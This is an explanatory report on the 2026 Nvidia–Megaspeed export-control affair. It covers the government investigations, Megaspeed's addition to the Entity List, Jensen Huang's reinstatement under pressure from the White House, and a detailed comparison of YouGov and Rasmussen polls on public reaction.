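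Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and says no verifiable evidence supports the allegations. It says that it cooperated with American inspections (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026) and that it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors. An honest count, compared with Nvidia's sales records, could settle most of the argument about smuggling. The count would be more credible if government inspectors did it, since Megaspeed is paying the lawyers and has had well over a year to prepare.

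The American and Singaporean inquiries became public in October 2025, a year before the reports about Jensen Huang. DIGITIMES Asia's *Singapore's Megaspeed faces US and local probes over alleged Nvidia chip diversion* describes both inquiries. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no reason to believe anyone was diverting its chips. By the government's account, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list about four months earlier. The two accounts are compatible, because a cautious company may drop a customer on suspicion alone, but the listing suggests that somebody at Nvidia was more worried than the public statement implied. A shareholder has since sued Jensen Huang and other officers and directors over statements about Megaspeed, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes, but the complaint contains only allegations.

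### Whether Nvidia interfered with the investigation

On 9 November The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had halted its investigation in 2025 and passed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators. The lawyer reportedly cited a senior Commerce official's agreement. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises the claim and the reply from Commerce officials, who said that the senior official had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfere in the case. Another Taiwanese report, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), names the lawyer as Tim Teter and the official as Jeff Kessler, and dates the contact to August 2025.

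EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department. In their joint statement, the two departments presented the handover as simply the next step after the June inspection. They said they wanted to correct "inaccurate information" in the press but did not specify which reports were wrong. They did not mention Teter or deny that Commerce had paused its work.

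These accounts may all be true. Investigators might have worried that the contact had tainted their case, and prosecutors might then have asked them to stand aside. A general counsel has good reason to talk to officials who have demanded the company's records. The contact would be improper if Teter had used Kessler's name to learn about the investigation or slow it down. Commerce's denial covers what Kessler did more than what Teter said.

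If Nvidia hoped to end the case, it failed, because the case moved from a department that mostly imposes fines and restrictions to one that can send people to prison. But fifteen months after the reported contact, no charges had become public. Even the worst version of that contact would connect the affair to the case only if Jensen Huang was behind it. A company's lawyer would try to protect it from a smuggling investigation regardless of whom the chief executive was seeing.

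### The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed

On 10 November the Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department had delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. According to 吳, the newspaper contrasted the delay with the stance of other departments, including the Treasury and the State Department. Newsweek described lawmakers of both parties "lining up" against Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Democratic senator Maria Cantwell challenged how Commerce had handled the restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

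Lutnick's department answered its critics in the joint statement, which attributes the investigation to "the excellent work of the Department of Commerce" under his leadership. This responds to the charge of neglect, but the statement leaves out the question about the Entity List. President Trump had by then said he would not replace Lutnick, according to a headline that 黃 links to.

*Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reported on 23 November that the Commerce Department had listed Megaspeed that day. The listing came thirteen days after the Financial Times story and a week after YouGov's last interview, on the same day that Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang. The order covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary. Anyone sending them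 goods covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse.

Bot Mutiny, a blog that quotes the order, notes that Commerce relied on a "significant risk" that these companies were or would become involved in diversion. Commerce did not claim to have proved that any diversion had happened. To list a company, officials need only reasonable cause based on specific facts, which is far less than prosecutors need for a conviction. Alibaba responded that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its reputation.

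The need for secrecy explains little of the seventeen months between the inspection and the listing. A listing tells the target that the government is suspicious, which may spoil a criminal investigation, but Megaspeed had known of the suspicion since at least June 2025, when the agents arrived, and it had been public since October. Prosecutors may have wanted to keep Megaspeed cooperative, or Commerce may have been reluctant to embarrass Nvidia or upset trade talks with Beijing. A committee of several departments decides on additions to the list by majority vote, so Commerce couldn't formally veto one, though as chair it could presumably slow one down. The listing came soon after the newspaper story, which suggests that the obstacles were not very great.

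The delay may have done little damage, because Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. A listing in the summer of 2025 would mainly have affected resellers and server makers that could still supply the company. Customs records should show whether they continued to.

Congress has also pursued the matter. The request from the three House chairs led to the twelve-hour interview in early December, and the Senate hearing followed. Jensen Huang was vague about much of his dealings with Alice Huang, but he gave dates for the relationship, which can be compared with the dates of the sales.

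### What the affair could have changed

The right-hand column of this table follows Jensen Huang's testimony, which nobody has independently confirmed in full.

| Date | Events at Megaspeed | Jensen and Alice Huang |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Becomes an Nvidia cloud partner; Swiftdata buys it in November | Meet late in the year, at a dinner for new cloud customers |
| 2024 | Commerce opens its investigation | Relationship begins late in the year |
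| February 2025 | Singapore opens its investigation | Relationship continues |
| May–June 2025 | Commerce requests Nvidia's records; Nvidia stops selling; agents inspect | Relationship continues |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's lawyer reportedly contacts investigators; Alice Huang leaves the company | Relationship continues |
| Early 2026 | Singapore's investigation of the company goes on | Relationship ends |
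| November 2026 | Commerce restricts remote access and lists Megaspeed | Relationship is over |

Megaspeed's Chinese origins, its partnership with Nvidia and the gap in the rules on renting chips all existed before the relationship began. The link with Alibaba probably did too, since a May 2026 report by the short seller Culper Research, which Mowshowitz quotes, dates a pledge involving Apex and Alibaba to June 2024. The activity that made the Commerce Department suspicious also came before the relationship, unless the department opened its investigation in the last weeks of 2024. Smugglers also don't need a relationship with a chief executive to get chips. The Justice Department has charged seventeen people in six other investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors.

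If Nvidia's chief executive was involved with the woman who ran Megaspeed when Nvidia stopped selling to it, the timing would count against the theory that she controlled Nvidia's decisions through him. However, Nvidia stopped the sales within weeks of a government request for its records and may have felt it had no choice.

Culper also quoted a current Megaspeed employee as saying that Alibaba's representatives came "every single time" Jensen Huang visited the company's facility. Short sellers like Culper profit when a share price falls, so Culper had a motive to make Nvidia look as bad as possible. If the employee was right, Jensen Huang had good reason to know who was using the chips. But he could have known that about any large customer, and Alibaba was allowed to rent the chips.

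Nvidia's files are the best place to look for a connection. In 2024 and 2025 it often had more orders than chips, so its staff had to decide which customers to supply first. If Megaspeed's delivery times or payment terms improved after late 2024 relative to those of similar cloud companies in Southeast Asia, and nobody in sales could give a commercial reason, the alleged relationship would be a plausible explanation. Records of the no-sell decision might also show how long it took and whether Jensen Huang argued against it.

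Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company spun off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped China evade export controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

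## Public opinion after Huang returned as chief executive

On 17 November, the day after YouGov finished the poll that produced the 54% figure, Nvidia's chairman told investors that the board did not intend to rehire Jensen Huang. Six days later, the board voted unanimously to rehire him. Pollsters then asked mostly about that decision and President Trump's part in it, and much less about the affair's effect on the country.

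### How Huang got his job back

The campaign for Huang's return began the day after Nvidia announced his resignation, with a petition called "Stand with Jensen". *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that many current and former employees, investors and Silicon Valley figures signed it, including Elon Musk. The petition asked the board to bring him back while the independent investigation went on, or until there was "compelling evidence" that Nvidia was better off without him. This put the burden of proof on his critics, whereas in security clearance decisions it falls on the applicant.

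Trump said on 16 November that he "would certainly not mind" if Huang got the job back. The next day Huang wrote on social media that he would be "honored" to return and that he had made "serious mistakes" in his personal life. The chairman, Harvey Jones, turned him down later that day on a call about Nvidia's quarterly results.

On Sunday 22 November, Trump posted that rehiring Huang would be best for the company and the country (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026). The New York Times reported that Trump had also asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026). Vance reportedly secured two assurances that the directors needed: that the administration did not see Huang as a threat to national security, and that he was not facing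 criminal charges. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) also describes officials strategising over the weekend and offering the company assurances.

The details about Vance come from unnamed people, but Trump himself confirmed the main point, telling CNBC on Monday that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). He would not say whether he had called in to the board meeting, only that he was "represented" there.

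In its statement, Nvidia mentioned input from "senior levels" of the government but did not name Trump. It said the directors had held a series of meetings with Huang and were satisfied with his candour. This is a little hard to reconcile with a WIRED report, also summarised by Newsroom America, that Huang had denied to the board that there was anything improper about his relationship with Alice Huang. He may have been more candid in the later meetings.

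### The arguments for and against

The arguments for bringing Huang back were almost all economic. Some investors had worried that Nvidia's investments in and support for other AI companies could weaken or collapse without him, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). Paul Graham, who founded the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in tech thought the board had made "a huge mistake" in letting him go.

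Investors also welcomed Huang's return. Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher on Monday, at $165.57, which implies a Friday close of about $124, roughly 48% below October's record of $239.24. Even after the jump, they were about 31% below the record. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was up 5% at midday. The rally is good evidence of Huang's value to shareholders, but it doesn't show that his return was safe for national security, because share prices reflect expected profits, and some of Nvidia's profits come from the kind of sales that worry security officials.

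On safety, the board relied on assurances from the administration, which was not a neutral party because it had asked for the decision those assurances made possible. Earlier that month, Attorney General Todd Blanche had told reporters that the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a Chinese spy. Trump said after the vote that the government had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law, though conduct can harm security without being a crime.

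Nvidia also offered new safeguards. It had recently formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security risks, and it began looking for a chief compliance officer, a new post. Supporters could fairly argue that Huang came back under closer supervision than before, though critics could reply that the new arrangements were still untested.

Much of the criticism was about who had made the decision. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said the rush to reinstate Huang showed "the need for Congress to act" and promised that his party would investigate. Inquisitr's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (2026) reports criticism from lawmakers in both parties. The conservative columnist Jonah Goldberg, whom Schwartz quotes, thought the board had "gelded itself" by giving in to political pressure and had exposed the company to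 "incalculable" shareholder lawsuits. This objection to political pressure does not depend on whether Alice Huang worked for anyone besides Megaspeed.

The reversal had a precedent. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Employees and investors pressed for his return, and no president claimed credit for it.

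### The Economist/YouGov poll of 27–30 November

Four days after the board's vote, YouGov began its next poll on the subject, interviewing 1,633 citizens. YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was* (2026) reports that about twice as many people called the reinstatement a bad idea as a good one, and that 19% approved of Trump's involvement while 60% disapproved.

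Twice as many respondents to YouGov's poll called Huang's return as chief executive a bad idea as called it a good one. Among Democrats, 64% called it a bad idea, compared with 27% of Republicans. If the parties made up about the same shares of the sample as in YouGov's usual targets, and independents fell somewhere between them, then 38% to 52% of all respondents called it a bad idea, about 19% to 26% called it a good one, and between a fifth and two-fifths took neither side. The title of YouGov's *Democrats in Congress become less unpopular, Nvidia reinstatement is panned, and more* (2026) is therefore a bit strong, because critics clearly outnumbered supporters but may have been less than half of the public.

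Trump's involvement was more unpopular than the return itself. At most 52% of respondents called the return a bad idea, while 60% disapproved of the president's role in it. At least 8%, and quite possibly twice as many, therefore objected to Trump's role without calling the return a bad idea. Some of them presumably thought that Huang should run Nvidia but that presidents should not intervene in such decisions. Others may have objected only because they dislike Trump.

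Dislike of Trump can't fully explain the low approval, though. If Republicans made up a third of the sample and everyone who approved was a Republican, about 58% of Republicans approved. Some independents and a few Democrats surely approved too, so the figure was probably nearer half. Presidents usually get much higher approval from their own party, so many Republicans seem to have been uneasy or had no opinion.

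The tables of the Economist/YouGov poll list several more questions, which match the public argument fairly closely:

- whether Huang's reinstatement was a threat to national security
- whether replacing him was a threat to the stock market
- whether Democrats should investigate him
- whether the United States should sell AI technology to China

A person can believe both that Huang's return endangers the country and that replacing him would have endangered the market. Anyone who believes both has to decide which matters more. This group is the most interesting one in the poll because its members accept the claims that each side relies on. An analyst couldn't identify them from the totals and would need to see how each person answered both questions.

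The question about investigating Huang is hard to interpret because it refers to an investigation by Democrats. Republicans who want Congress to investigate Nvidia might still say no, particularly after Schumer had promised to investigate the administration as well. Support for an investigation in Congress came from both parties, since the Republican chairs of three House committees were already preparing to interview Huang.

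The question about selling AI technology to China is about policy, and a respondent could favour trade and still be appalled by the affair. But in the list of tables, the China question comes just before the one about Huang's reinstatement. If YouGov asked them in that order, respondents had just been thinking about American technology going to China, which could easily have made his return look worse.

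### What Rasmussen found

Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters whether the Trump administration had been justified in pushing for the reinstatement. The result was also negative, but much less so.

| | Economist/YouGov | Rasmussen Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 27–30 November | 30 November–1 December |
| Respondents | 1,633 adult citizens | 1,121 likely voters |
| How they answered | Online | By telephone and online |
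| For Trump's role | 19% approved | 32% thought it justified |
| Against it | 60% disapproved | 48% thought it unjustified |
| Neither | About 21% | 21% |

Opponents led by 41 points in YouGov's poll and by 16 in Rasmussen's. Rasmussen's published margin of error of 3 points is about what the standard formula for a simple random sample gives for 1,121 people, so it probably doesn't account for weighting. If Rasmussen's weights were as uneven as YouGov's, the margin of error would be nearer 4 points. Even then, chance could account for only about 8 of the 25 points between the two leads.

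Differences in the answer options look like the least promising explanation for the gap between the polls. Rasmussen had about 13 points more on Trump's side than YouGov and 12 points fewer against him, but the share of unsure respondents was practically the same. That share usually differs when one pollster makes it easier to decline to answer. YouGov may have offered degrees of approval, such as "somewhat approve", but a milder option would, if anything, have drawn a few more people to Trump's side.

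Rasmussen also surveyed only likely voters, while YouGov surveyed adult citizens. Likely voters are the people a pollster expects to vote, and they tend to be older and to follow politics more closely than other citizens. But this difference can't explain much of the gap between the two polls either. The Census Bureau estimates that about 65% of adult citizens voted in 2024. If likely voters made up the same share of YouGov's sample and answered exactly as Rasmussen's did, those who approved would be 21% of the whole sample. That is above YouGov's 19%, even if none of the other citizens approved. To match YouGov's disapproval figure, about 82% of those other citizens would also have had to disapprove, though people who seldom vote are usually more likely to say they are unsure.

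The political make-up of the samples probably accounts for some of the 13-point difference in support. Rasmussen's results have long tended to be better for Republicans than other pollsters' results, and in 2024 the polling site 538 dropped them from its averages. But if half of Republicans and 5% of Democrats backed Trump's role, a sample with five points more Republicans and five points fewer Democrats would show only about 2 points more support. A 13-point difference would require a very lopsided sample.

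The polling method may also have affected the results. Pulse Opinion Research, which conducts Rasmussen's interviews, has traditionally combined automated calls to landlines with an online panel. People who still answer a landline are an unusual group, even after weighting.

The wording of the questions is probably the largest single cause of the gap between the polls, although nobody has tested it. Approving of something roughly means liking it, while calling it justified only means accepting that there was a good enough reason for it. Somebody who disliked seeing a president pressure a private company, but had watched the markets fall on Friday and rise sharply on Monday, could sensibly disapprove of the push and still call it justified. YouGov also asked about Trump personally, while Rasmussen asked about his administration, which may have mattered to people who react strongly to his name.

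Rasmussen's question mentioned the affair and the accusation of spying for China's Communist government. That difference in wording should have reduced support for the administration, but support was higher. Either the mention had little effect on people who already knew the story, or something else outweighed it.

Rasmussen and YouGov both found that most people who took a side were against Trump's role, with 60% against it in Rasmussen's poll and 76% in YouGov's. Rasmussen described voters as "divided" in its headline, while YouGov described the reinstatement as "panned", which makes the results sound further apart than they are. The next poll might well fall between these figures, or outside them if the wording changes again.

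### The question of 23 November

On the day of the board's vote, YouGov asked in its daily polling whether people approved of Huang's return. The question described the decision as the board's and did not mention the affair or Trump.

The question of 23 November is useful to compare with the later poll. Partisans tend to answer differently once an idea has a president's name on it, so Democrats and Republicans were probably closer together on this question than on Trump's involvement. But many people probably answered within hours of the news, when they had heard little except that Huang was back and that shares were rising sharply. Others probably didn't know why he had left, and may have approved of a founder's return as they would at any other company.

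### What Nvidia's brand score measures

YouGov also tracks what people think of companies through its BrandIndex service, which updates 16 measures daily. YouGov concluded from such data that Nvidia's image had suffered after the affair became public.

Most of these measures are net scores. For general impression, YouGov shows people a list of brands and asks which they feel positive about, then which they feel negative about. A brand's score is the percentage of people who feel positive about it minus the percentage who feel negative, so it can run from −100 to +100. Other measures cover quality, value for money, whether customers would recommend the brand, and whether people have lately heard good or bad things about it.

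A fall in a net score can reflect either lost admiration or new hostility, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them. In the example, it drops from +20 to +10 if 10% of respondents go from admiring to neutral, which looks like disappointment, or if 10% go from neutral to hostile, which looks like anger.

Unlike the polls, daily tracking began before the scandal, so YouGov can compare Nvidia's November score with its September score on the same questions. No baseline exists for the claim about national security, because nobody had a reason to ask about it before the story broke.

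But the score covers the whole company. Many Americans know Nvidia as a maker of graphics cards for games, and they can like the cards while thinking the chief executive was reckless. Others own shares, directly or through a pension, and those shares had just lost nearly half their value. That loss might have lowered their opinion of Nvidia even if they never thought about China. YouGov also published its analysis while Huang was out of the job, so the fall it describes can't be a reaction to his return.

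### Whether the 54% rose or fell

The later results measure opinion on a different question from the 54%, so they do not update that figure. Among people who took a side, 76% disapproved of Trump's involvement in late November, and the same share had said in mid-November that the affair had compromised security. This match is a coincidence and does not show that opinion held steady.

The nearest substitute is YouGov's question on whether the reinstatement threatened national security, but that concerns the future, while YouGov's mid-November headline figure of 54% concerns harm already done. Someone who thinks that Alice Huang learned a good deal from Jensen Huang, but that his return is harmless because the relationship is over and many people in Washington are now watching him, would count towards the 54% but not towards the later figure. Someone who doubts that she learned anything, but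 thinks a man who hid such a relationship shouldn't be in charge of Nvidia, would count only towards the later figure. If the later figure were 45%, the 54% could still have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

YouGov repeated one question about Huang. It asked whether respondents viewed him favourably or unfavourably in the mid-November Economist/YouGov poll and again two weeks later, so the two results can show whether his popularity changed. In April, before the scandal, Verasight found that 18% of adults had a favourable opinion of him and 12% an unfavourable one, though its survey also offered a neutral answer. But his popularity could have recovered with the share price while people still believed that secrets had leaked.

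To measure a change in the 54%, YouGov would have to ask the same question again, preferably in the same place in the questionnaire. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3.2 points, so the margin for the difference between two polls is about 4.5 points. A second result anywhere from 50% to 58% would be too close to the first to count as a change.

News since mid-November gave people reasons to become either more or less worried about the affair. Reports of tracked contacts between Alice Huang and the Ministry of State Security, and the blacklisting of Megaspeed, could have convinced some doubters that it threatened national security. But the president had publicly vouched for Jensen Huang, and the government had told Nvidia that he posed no risk.

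Trump's support for Huang also gave Republicans a party line, which they had mostly lacked when YouGov asked about the affair. If the share of Republicans who said yes had fallen by ten points after 23 November and the share of Democrats had risen by ten, a repeat of the question would still have found a total of 54%, because the parties are about the same size. Only the breakdown by party would have shown the change.

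Both pollsters had finished by 1 December, two days before Huang testified to the Senate, so none of these surveys could have measured the public's reaction to his testimony.
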